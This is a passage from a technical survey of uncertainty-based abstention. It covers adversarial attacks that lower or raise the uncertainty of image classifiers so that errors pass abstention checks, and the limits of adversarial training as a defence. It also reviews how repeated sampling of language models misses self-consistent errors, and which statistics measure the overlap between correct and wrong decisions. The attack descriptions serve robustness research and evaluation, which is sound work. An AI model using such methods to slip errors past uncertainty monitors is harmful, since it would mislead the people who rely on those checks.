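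As the previous section showed, an attack can lower every variance without destroying the ranking. In a second experiment, Ledda and colleagues tested the ranking by mixing 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the models weren't trained on, and attacking only the CIFAR-100 images. Without an attack, abstaining on high uncertainty mostly removed CIFAR-100 images. As the attack was allowed to change the images more, abstaining began to remove CIFAR-10 images first.

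### Overlap from attacks aimed only at accuracy

For some years, researchers hoped that variance would reveal attacks on accuracy. They reasoned that altered images should lie away from the training data, so different versions of a model should disagree about them. Smith and Gal reported evidence for this in 2018, using dropout on photographs of cats and dogs.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, checked the code behind this and similar claims and found that the encouraging results depended on implementation errors. In Smith and Gal's experiment, information leaked between test images, the noisy comparison images were badly cropped, and the code converted the network's outputs to probabilities twice. After Feng and colleagues fixed these problems, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the system abstained more. Epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. The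 experiment measured epistemic uncertainty with mutual information, which Smith and Gal had shown to be closely related to variance, so the result very probably applies to variance too.

Other papers had claimed that Bayesian networks resist attacks on accuracy. In one case, the reported accuracy under attack was 97.0% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Numerical problems had made the attack ineffective, and the corrected accuracy was 2.2%.

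Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests with an attacker who knew the model fully. Half of the test images were clean and half altered, and the system abstained when entropy was high. The table shows selective accuracy averaged over abstention rates from 0% to 99%. If the attack makes the model misclassify every altered image, a perfect uncertainty score gives 87.5%, a random one 50%, and a fully reversed one 12.5%.

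| Data and method | Single-step attack on accuracy | Repeated-step attack on accuracy | Attack on accuracy and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Markov chain sampling | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space variational inference | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The middle column shows that the altered images mostly had lower entropy than the clean ones, even though the attacker ignored uncertainty. Markov chain sampling, the closest approach to exact Bayesian inference, is a partial exception. It stayed above the random level on MNIST but fell slightly below it on a similar set of clothing images. The method was practical only for a small network of about 100,000 parameters, so nobody knows whether larger networks would have the same advantage.

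Ledda and colleagues' 2023 experiments suggest why abstention still worked against the weak attack. As an attack pushes an image from one class towards another, the variance first rises because the versions of the model disagree about images near the boundary. If the attack continues, the versions agree on the wrong class and the variance falls again. A weak attack may leave the image near the boundary, where a variance threshold can detect it.

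Variance can still help detect stronger attacks on accuracy. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty rose sharply when three standard attacks, two of them iterative, caused a classifier of face photographs to fail, and it recommends using this rise as a warning signal. But these attacks weren't designed to keep the uncertainty low.

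### Familiar inputs made to look less certain than unfamiliar ones

Arce and colleagues tested an attack on abstention using a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST. Half of the test images were digits and half were letters, which the network could not classify correctly. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and combined two changes, raising the entropy of the digits and lowering that of the letters. Without the attack, answering only the lowest-entropy images gave high accuracy because most of them were digits. Under attack, accuracy on the answered images fell sharply at every threshold.

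The score was again entropy. By the inequality above, the letters that the attack gave low entropy would also have low variance across the network's posterior samples. The digits that it gave high entropy need not have high variance, so the result applies only partly to variance. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, which suggests that in this setting overloading a fallback system takes less effort than slipping errors past it.

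Incomplete knowledge hampers some attackers more than others. Against a model of wine quality, attacks that Arce and colleagues designed for a different network architecture worked almost as well as attacks designed with full knowledge. In the simple linear regression, an attacker with different training data and a different prior never raised the variance as intended.

### Does adversarial training protect the uncertainty?

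Adversarial training, the standard way to defend a model's accuracy against attacks, trains the model on altered inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* that this training also protects uncertainty estimates, without a special defence.

Their reasoning has a part for each direction of attack. With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary. If an attacker can't push an input across the boundary, the attacker can't push its entropy to the maximum either. Lowering the entropy is harder because adversarially trained models start out less confident. Suppose the true probability of a class is $z$, and an attacker can shift the model's output by up to $\beta$. Training then minimises

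$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

over the model's output $\alpha$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1).$$

For $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the model outputs 0.74 instead of 0.9. Its entropy is 0.57 nats instead of 0.33, so the attacker has to lower the entropy by more to make the model look certain.

They tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers and measured the range between the lowest and highest entropy an attacker could produce for each image. Excluding one model whose measurement they consider unreliable, the average range on CIFAR-10 was between 0.34 and 0.92 nats, depending on the model, out of a possible 2.30. On ImageNet it was between 1.35 and 2.27, out of 6.91. They also compared a defended and an undefended model in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The average range was 0.25 nats for the defended model and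 2.64 for the undefended one, out of 3.04. The two models had different architectures, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

This is good evidence that adversarial training limits how far an attacker can move the entropy. It is weaker evidence that abstention keeps working, because abstention depends on how inputs are ranked. The formula for $\alpha$ shows how the ranking can be wrong. An input with $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.3$ gets an output of 0.66, while one with $z=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$ gets 0.74, so the model is less confident about the input it is more likely to get right.

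In a ranking test, Ledda and colleagues checked whether entropy could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images of ten unfamiliar classes. For six adversarially trained networks, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 without an attack. When the attacker lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five networks and to 0.35 for the sixth. The sixth had one of the highest accuracies without an attack among the 15 CIFAR-10 models and respectable accuracy under attack, so neither accuracy indicated that its AUROC would fall so far.

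Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, studied abstention itself and are less optimistic. They compared many forms of adversarial training under the same conditions and found that several raised accuracy under attack but made the uncertainty ranking worse. They propose training against an attacker who distorts both the model's decisions and its uncertainty, and report a better balance between accuracy and ranking than earlier methods. Their main comparison uses AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks on accuracy, so it doesn't show how well the method works against an attacker who targets the abstention score.

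Galil and El-Yaniv also tried their attack on an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0. The training halved the average selective risk against very small changes, from 29% to 14%. It made no useful difference at the size used in the table above (57%, compared with 55% for the ordinary network). They suggest that adversarial training concentrates on changes large enough to flip a decision, and that an attack on uncertainty doesn't need changes that large.

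None of these tests of adversarial training measured variance across ensemble members or dropout passes. Ledda and colleagues explain that nearly all publicly available robust models are single deterministic networks, which have no such variance. Their theory also covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium. Anyone using adversarial training to defend a variance threshold would have to test it on their own ensemble.

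### Why the attacker in a test must know the abstention rule

According to Ledda and colleagues' earlier paper, Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017 to reject CIFAR-10 images whose dropout variance was above 0.02. The rule caught 96% of images altered by attackers who didn't know about it, and rejected only 1% of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner then built an attack that took the rule into account, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The rule still made the attack harder, because it required noticeably larger changes to the images.

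Keeping the abstention rule secret is a weak substitute for testing it. Users can often see when a system abstains, and Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on top-class probability reversed the variance ranking without using the variance.

A failed attack is also poor evidence of safety, as the drop from 97.0% to 2.2% shows. Feng and colleagues recommend attacks designed for the whole system, including ones that target accuracy and uncertainty together. They also advise increasing the permitted change to the input, because if the model never breaks, the attack may be faulty. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) follows part of this advice by testing its defences against attacks on accuracy alone, an attack that raises entropy, and Feng and colleagues' combined attack.

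Such a test has to measure coverage as well as selective accuracy, because an attacker who makes correct decisions look uncertain may cause the system to abstain on most cases while selective accuracy barely changes.

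## Does repeated sampling of a language model fail in the same way?

The models discussed so far produce numbers or class probabilities, but a language model produces text. Text has no variance in the ordinary sense, but it can differ between runs because the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability and usually draws one at random. Ten runs on one question can therefore give ten different answers, and a system can abstain when the answers disagree.

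### From variance to disagreement

Let $p_c$ be the share of samples that give answer $c$. If we code each sample as 1 for the answer it gives and 0 for every other answer, the variances for each answer add up to $1-\sum_c p_c^2$, so disagreement is a kind of variance. Most studies instead use the entropy of these shares, which is also zero when all samples agree.

*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that entropy over exact wordings is a poor score because it counts rewording as uncertainty. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning. In the version that *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses, the language model generates five answers and a separate model compares them in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, and the entropy is computed over the groups.

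*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives a real example of a wrong answer with a semantic entropy of zero. When asked what a third divided by a half is, the model repeatedly divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6, but the correct answer is two-thirds. The table shows an invented variant with ten samples per question.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy by wording | Entropy by meaning |
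|---|---|---|---|
| A third divided by a half | "6" nine times, "2/3" once | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The same | "2/3" four times, "two-thirds" three times, "It is 2/3" twice, "4/6" once | 1.28 | 0 |
| Name a desert animal | Camel four times, scorpion three times, fennec fox twice, addax once | 1.28 | 1.28 |

With a threshold of 0.5 on the entropy by meaning, the system answers "6" and abstains on the desert animal question, although every animal in the list is a correct answer.

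The second row also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose the samples include their reasoning, and five multiply by two while the other five convert to sixths. The comparing model may classify neither text as entailing the other. The ten correct answers would then form two groups with an entropy of 0.69, more than twice that of the set with nine wrong answers.

Repeated sampling keeps the model's weights fixed and varies only the draw, whereas dropout and ensembles vary the model itself. With one fixed model, the epistemic term $v(x)$ from the first section is zero, and the answers vary only as much as the model's own probabilities imply. Disagreement among the answers is therefore closer to top-class probability and entropy than to predictive variance.

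The amount of disagreement also depends on the sampling temperature. Lowering it makes likely tokens even more likely. If a model gives the more likely of two one-token answers a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, that probability rises to 0.94 at temperature 0.5. The chance that ten samples all give that answer rises from 11% to 55%, so a disagreement threshold chosen at one temperature doesn't carry over to another. *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty errors at 0.5 than at 1 in Mistral models, as this calculation would suggest.

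### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Repeated sampling detects errors well when a model gives a different made-up answer each time. Farquhar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) used semantic entropy to detect such errors, called confabulations. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes confabulations as arbitrary and incorrect generations.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much error detection depends on the type of error. They took each model's most likely answer to science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA), then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the wrong answer, and inconsistent otherwise. The table gives the error-detection AUROC of semantic entropy for each type, with SciQ first.

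| Model | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.46, 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.48, 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.54, 0.44 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.36, 0.45 |

The right-hand column follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors have no disagreement, and some correct answers have a little, so the AUROC can hardly be much above 0.5. The practical effect depends on how common these errors are, because the AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two types, weighted by their shares of the errors. If the AUROC is 0.47 for self-consistent errors and 0.90 for the rest, the overall AUROC is 0.81 when a fifth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.64 when three-fifths are.

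The share of errors that are self-consistent seems to grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models are more accurate, but sampling detects a smaller share of their remaining errors.

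*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three models on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, and drew eight further samples per question at temperature 0.7. The table shows the results if the system answers only when all eight agree and abstains otherwise.

| Model | Full-coverage accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Share of errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | 77% | 63% |
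| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 36% | 86% | 13% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the reported shares of unanimous wrong answers, 19% and 5%, on the assumption that these are shares of all answers.)

So the same rule, with no disagreement allowed, lets through most of Qwen's errors but few of the other model's. Qwen is more accurate than the other model when both answer everything, but less accurate after abstention, when it answers more than twice as many questions. A stricter threshold can't help Qwen because the rule already allows no disagreement. For the third model, Gemma-2-9B, 14% of answers were unanimous and wrong. On a second financial dataset, this share was lower for all three models, at 4% to 7%.

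Popular misconceptions are another source of repeated errors. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions target these misconceptions. The entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, with an AUROC of only 0.58. TruthfulQA was built to provoke confident errors, so it's close to a worst case.

### High certainty despite knowing the answer

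A model can also be confidently wrong about something it answers correctly in another context. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They then put each question into a different context, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. They scored certainty with measures that included semantic entropy, and separated certain answers from uncertain ones at the threshold that made the fewest mistakes on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain, depending on the model, the context and the measure.

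For every model and score, the same questions produced confident errors in two different contexts more often than chance would predict, so random noise doesn't explain these errors. Simhi and colleagues also compared three scores for deciding when to abstain, and the diversity of sampled answers missed more errors than token probability or predictive entropy did. However, they picked contexts known to cause errors, so the 10% to 40% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

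Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, appears to make the problem worse. In one comparison, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that, among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. Samples rarely disagree at such high probabilities. The entropy of the model's final-layer token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so it captured some information about errors that sampling missed.

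Some apparent high-certainty errors come from mistakes in the evaluation. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* found low-entropy "errors" where the reference answer was wrong or the grading model had misjudged a correct answer. This probably explains few of the cases above, since Tan and colleagues checked 300 of their grades by hand and disagreed with one.

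### Ambiguous questions

The desert-animal example is part of a wider problem. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) studied it using 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has more than one acceptable answer. The third lacks a detail needed to answer it, so only a request for clarification counts as correct.

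A model that spreads its probability evenly over $N$ equally good answers has an entropy of $\log N$. If it names each of the two factions half the time, its entropy is 0.69, again more than for the nine wrong answers in the table. When a question lacked details, models usually picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary wrong answers. Questions with several good answers therefore raise the uncertainty of correct answers, while questions with missing details lower the uncertainty of wrong ones, and both effects increase the overlap.

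The next table gives each method's score, averaged over five models. The score is the share of the possible improvement from abstaining that the method achieves over abstention rates up to 75%. Random abstention scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Agreement between samples | Confidence stated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.589 | 0.511 | 0.611 |
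| Several correct answers | 0.429 | 0.386 | 0.262 |
| One correct answer, plus questions with missing details | 0.444 | 0.358 | 0.422 |
| All three types | 0.425 | 0.320 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods in the study got worse when either kind of question was added, but semantic entropy kept roughly three-quarters of its value. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result, with uncertainty scores close to random on ambiguous questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that giving an error predictor information about a question's ambiguity made its uncertainty scores more useful for every model and dataset tested, which supports the diagnosis.

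Hedged wording doesn't reliably identify wrong answers either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), when models answered questions with missing context, they were wrong 52% of the time. They hedged 27% of those wrong answers, compared with 22% of wrong answers to fully specified questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Over all questions, hedging detected errors with an AUROC of 0.56.

### Do separate models disagree more?

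Repeated sampling can't reveal an error that a model always makes, but comparing its answers with a second model's might. Early evidence came from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained ensembles of reward models so that disagreement between members would expose answers with undeservedly high scores. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. But even the separately pretrained members shared some error patterns, which the language models learned to exploit.

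Later findings are mixed on whether different models make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch reported in 2026 that language models used as judges err on the same items as decision models, a cheaper kind of judge. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap for self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Sharing a consistent error is a stricter condition than both models being wrong, and free-text questions allow many more wrong answers than a judge's short list of options. So separate models probably add more information for open questions than for grading, but neither study directly tested reward-model ensembles.

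### Decision models under distribution shift

A decision model chooses from a fixed list, such as the departments that could handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability in a single pass. Repeatedly sampling an option from those probabilities would only give a noisier estimate of them. Results on these probabilities therefore also apply to repeated sampling, unless the model reasons before it chooses.

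In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether abstention could keep the error rate of such models below 10% under distribution shift. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models and chose each threshold on labelled data. For every method except the conformal one, the threshold had to pass a statistical test of whether its selective risk was below 10%. The test's guarantee holds only for data similar to the data used in the test. They then applied the thresholds to nine shifted datasets, with three training runs per model, which gives 27 tests.

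| Abstention rule | Coverage, 0.6B model | Selective risk | Tests above 10% | Coverage, 4B model | Selective risk | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |

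The learned score combines entropy, top-class probability, the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. The full method adds further signals and can switch to a stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs. Conformal prediction controls how often its sets of options contain the right one. It doesn't control the selective risk, so its failures are less surprising.

Several rules broke the limit repeatedly, even though their average risks look acceptable. The main cause was the threshold, not the ranking. All the main scores detected errors about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.76 for the small model and 0.80 to 0.81 for the larger one. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single probability threshold doesn't carry over between tasks with different numbers of options.

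No threshold could have worked for the small model at a useful coverage on two datasets, Banking77 (77 types of bank-customer request) and Twitter-Fin (20 topics of financial news). Even the 5% most confident decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, though these figures are rough because they come from only about 25 decisions per dataset. The overall error rates were higher, at about 81% and 62%, so confidence still gave some indication of which decisions were correct.

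Saeed and colleagues also varied the number of options on Banking77, so the ranking can be compared with a random one, as with the corrupted satellite images.

| Options offered | Accuracy | Area under the risk-coverage curve | Excess area relative to a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.2% | 0.056 | 22% |
| 20 | 62.0% | 0.193 | 37% |
| 77 | 18.6% | 0.695 | 62% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two, and 100% again means a random ranking.)

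More options lowered accuracy and worsened the ranking. In a simulated stream of inputs, the learned score was safe on Banking77 and Twitter-Fin because it withheld every decision. It did worse on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where the small model answered 18% of the questions with an error rate of 27% and the larger model answered 67% with an error rate of 16%.

Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some lists, so every choice was wrong. The full method abstained on only about 40% of these cases with either model, and for the larger model the rate ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs.

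### Video questions with most of the frames removed

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, kept the task the same but reduced the evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that accepts images and text, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence. Ortiz showed it up to 18 frames per video, then six.

| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
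|---|---|---|
| Error rate on all answers | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Median stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

When two-thirds of the frames were removed, the error rate rose by 3.8 percentage points and mean confidence fell by 2.8. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in confidence that it doesn't follow the available evidence. But the drop is reasonable given the similarly small rise in errors, since many of the questions could evidently still be answered from the remaining six frames. Abstention also worked, because the old threshold kept the selective risk at about 9%, although coverage fell.

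The model's option probabilities, which Ortiz obtained with a separate prompt, are less reassuring. When the model received six frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average top-class probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The stated confidence also worked unevenly across question types. For questions about what is visible in the scene, coverage stayed at 81% with six frames, while accuracy on the answered questions fell from 92.6% to 86.4%. That drop is about five answers, so it needs a larger test.

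## Which statistics show how much the two distributions overlap?

To measure the overlap, an engineer runs the model on labelled cases held out from training, records the predictive variance for each case, and marks each decision correct or incorrect. For a regression model, "incorrect" can mean an error above a chosen tolerance. The engineer plots one histogram of the variance for correct decisions and another for incorrect ones, scaling each to an area of 1 so that both shapes are visible even if errors are rare.

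The horizontal axis should be logarithmic. Inputs A, B and C from the first section had variances of 0.037, 0.0002 and 0.00002, so on a linear axis with bins 0.01 wide, B and C would land in the same bin. Taking logarithms keeps the inputs in the same order, so it doesn't affect statistics based on ranking. It also doesn't change the true overlap, which follows from a proof in *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability* (Zhang, Inácio and de Carvalho, 2025), but an estimate from a histogram still depends on the bins. A variance of zero has no logarithm, so it needs its own bar. Repeatedly sampling a language model produces many zero variances, one for each unanimous set of answers.

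The histograms are worth keeping alongside the statistics because they can show differences that AUROC misses. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) compares hypothetical detectors of unfamiliar images, three of which have a perfect AUROC. One has a wide gap between its two histograms and another has almost none, so a small change in the scores or the threshold would cause errors in the second but not the first.

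### Definitions

As before, $F_c(t)$ and $F_w(t)$ are the shares of correct and wrong decisions with variance below $t$, and $p$ is full-coverage accuracy. Let $f_c$ and $f_w$ be the two densities. The overlap coefficient is the area they share:

$$\mathrm{OVL}=\int \min\{f_c(v),f_w(v)\}\,dv .$$

If the log-variances of correct and incorrect decisions are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $d$ apart, the overlap coefficient is $2\Phi(-|d|/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient* (Alcaraz-Peñalba, Franco-Pereira and Pardo, 2026) gives this formula and a longer one for unequal standard deviations.

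Medical statisticians call the gap $J(t)=F_c(t)-F_w(t)$ the Youden index. Its sign determines whether abstaining raises or lowers accuracy. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest absolute value of $J(t)$ at any threshold. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that AUROC equals ½ plus the average of $J(t)$ when $t$ is drawn from the distribution of all the scores.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC of $1-p+p\ln p$, where $p$ is the accuracy, because the model must also answer the inputs it gets wrong as coverage approaches 100%. Subtracting this value from the measured AURC gives the excess area.

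Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, replace selective risk with the share of all inputs that the model answers wrongly, $(1-p)F_w(t)$. They call the area under this new curve AUGRC and derive

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,p(1-p)+\tfrac12(1-p)^2 .$$

This is half the probability that two randomly chosen cases are both wrong, or that only one is wrong and it has the lower variance.

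The table shows all six statistics for the running example, where accuracy is 80% and correct decisions have a mean log-variance of 0. The last row is the earlier case where half of the wrong decisions have a mean of 2 and the other half have a mean of −2.

| Mean log-variance of wrong decisions | Overlap coefficient | KS distance | AUROC | AURC | Excess area | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
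| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.136 | 0.114 | 0.078 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.100 |
| −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.278 | 0.256 | 0.122 |
| 2 for half, −2 for half | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.298 | 0.276 | 0.100 |

The rows for 0.5 and −0.5 have the same overlap coefficient and KS distance, although abstaining on high variance raises accuracy in one and lowers it in the other. AUROC shows the direction of the difference, and so does $J(t)$ if its sign is kept, since the largest gap is +0.20 in one row and −0.20 in the other.

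Ignoring direction helps Zhang and colleagues because they want to screen many candidate biomarkers at once, and one that falls with disease is as useful as one that rises. Similarly, an overlap well below 1 shows that the variance contains information about errors. But a rule that abstains only above a threshold can use that information only if wrong decisions have higher variances than correct ones.

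The KS distance describes only one threshold, which may not be practical. When $d=0.5$, the gap is largest at a log-variance of 0.25, where the model would answer just 56% of inputs.

### Why the number of crossings matters

The maximum Youden index $J$ equals one minus the overlap coefficient ($\mathrm{OVL}$) only if the two densities cross once. $1-\mathrm{OVL}$ is the total area by which $f_c$ exceeds $f_w$. If the densities cross once and correct decisions are on the low side, all of that area lies below the crossing, so a threshold placed there gives $J = 1-\mathrm{OVL}$.

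In the last row of the table, the densities cross twice, at log-variances of about −1.34 and 1.34. The gap $J$ is −0.28 at the first crossing and +0.28 at the second. The true overlap is 0.43, but one minus the KS distance gives 0.72. The positive and negative gaps cancel in the average, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as if the variance carried no information.

This complication is common, because the density curves of two normal distributions with different spreads always cross twice. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (Sewak and Hothorn, 2022) states the equality without the condition, but the equality does hold for the models it later uses, in which one distribution is a shifted copy of the other.

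*A novel statistical approach for two-sample testing based on the overlap coefficient* (Komaba, Johno and Nakamoto, 2022) estimates the overlap without histograms. The method cuts the axis into intervals, adds up the smaller of the two groups' shares in each interval, and chooses the cuts that minimize the total. With one cut, the result is exactly one minus the KS distance. With as many cuts as there are points where the two density curves cross, the result converges to the true overlap as the samples grow.

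In simulations with two normal distributions that had the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the two-cut version of this method detected the difference more often than the Mann-Whitney test, which uses the same statistic as AUROC. The Mann-Whitney test did better when the distributions had equal spreads and means 0.2 apart. An engineer who doesn't yet know whether to expect a difference in mean or in spread therefore needs both kinds of statistic.

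### How much should a confident error count?

In the table's last row, AUROC and AUGRC are the same as for identical distributions, but AURC is at its worst. AURC differs because it gives more weight to errors among the most trusted decisions. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC weights each wrong decision by $-\ln c$, where $c$ is the coverage at which the model first answers it. An error among the most trusted 1% of decisions has a weight of at least 4.6, compared with 0.69 for one at 50% coverage and 0.11 for one at 90%.

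Researchers disagree about whether this is a good weighting. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended AURC as the main measure for all work on detecting a classifier's errors. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, argued that AURC puts far too much weight on confident errors. In one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, a method had higher accuracy and a better AUROC than entropy over dropout passes but a worse AURC. The difference came from a few of its 446 errors, and the images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Across six datasets and 13 scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three top-ranked scores on five of the datasets.

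The objection is sound for benchmarks with noisy labels, but at a fixed accuracy AUGRC is only a rescaled AUROC, so it doesn't reveal the confident errors in the last row of the table. It seems better to compute both AURC and AUGRC and to check the lowest-variance errors by hand, since a few mislabelled cases among them can account for a bad AURC.

Both areas also depend heavily on accuracy. A model with 40% accuracy has an AURC of 0.23 even with a perfect ranking, which is worse than the 0.20 of a model with 80% accuracy and a random ranking. The excess area only partly corrects for this, because a random ranking has an excess area of 0.18 at 80% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, therefore divides the excess area by the excess area of a random ranking. This is the ratio used above for the corrupted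 satellite images.

AUROC, the overlap coefficient and the KS distance do not depend on accuracy, so they can mislead when the method of obtaining the variance also changes the decisions. Jaeger and colleagues point out that such a method can improve its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right with an AUROC of 0.64. Adding dropout then makes 100 randomly chosen correct decisions wrong and gives them the highest variances. The AUROC rises to 0.82, although accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and AUGRC worsens from 0.037 to 0.049.

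None of the six statistics depends on how serious the errors are. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this for AURC and the excess area. Two systems whose errors occupy the same ranks get the same value, even if one system's errors are much more serious.

Published AURC values may also differ for technical reasons. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) averages the curve starting at a coverage of one case, which gives slightly larger values than integrating from zero. It also notes that pooling predictions from several trained models gives a different area from averaging the models' separate areas. Pooling is even riskier for variances because their size depends on the dropout rate and the model. When scores are tied, *ShiftGuard* uses the expected risk under a random order, so the order of the data file doesn't affect the result.

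### Why a ratio of means is weak evidence

Some studies report only that wrong decisions have a higher average variance, which doesn't show how much the two distributions overlap. When $d=0.5$ and the log-variances have a standard deviation of 1, the average variance of wrong decisions is 1.65 times that of correct ones and the AUROC is 0.64. With the same ratio, the AUROC would be 0.92 if the standard deviation were 0.25, and 0.57 if it were 2.

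In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) found a case of this in hospital records. They trained Bayesian networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die, then tested how well three epistemic scores distinguished those patients from newborns, who were not in the training data.

| Score | Newborns' mean divided by patients' mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Variance summed over classes | 1.71 | 0.778 |
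| Mutual information | 1.61 | 0.802 |
| Variance divided by class probability | 1.62 | 0.815 |

Variance had the largest ratio and the lowest AUROC. Toure and Stephens explain that most variances in both groups were close to zero, but each group also had a long tail of high values. A few large values can greatly change an average without changing how most cases rank. A deep ensemble gave the same pattern, with a ratio of 2.72 for variance, but its three AUROCs were only 0.003 apart.

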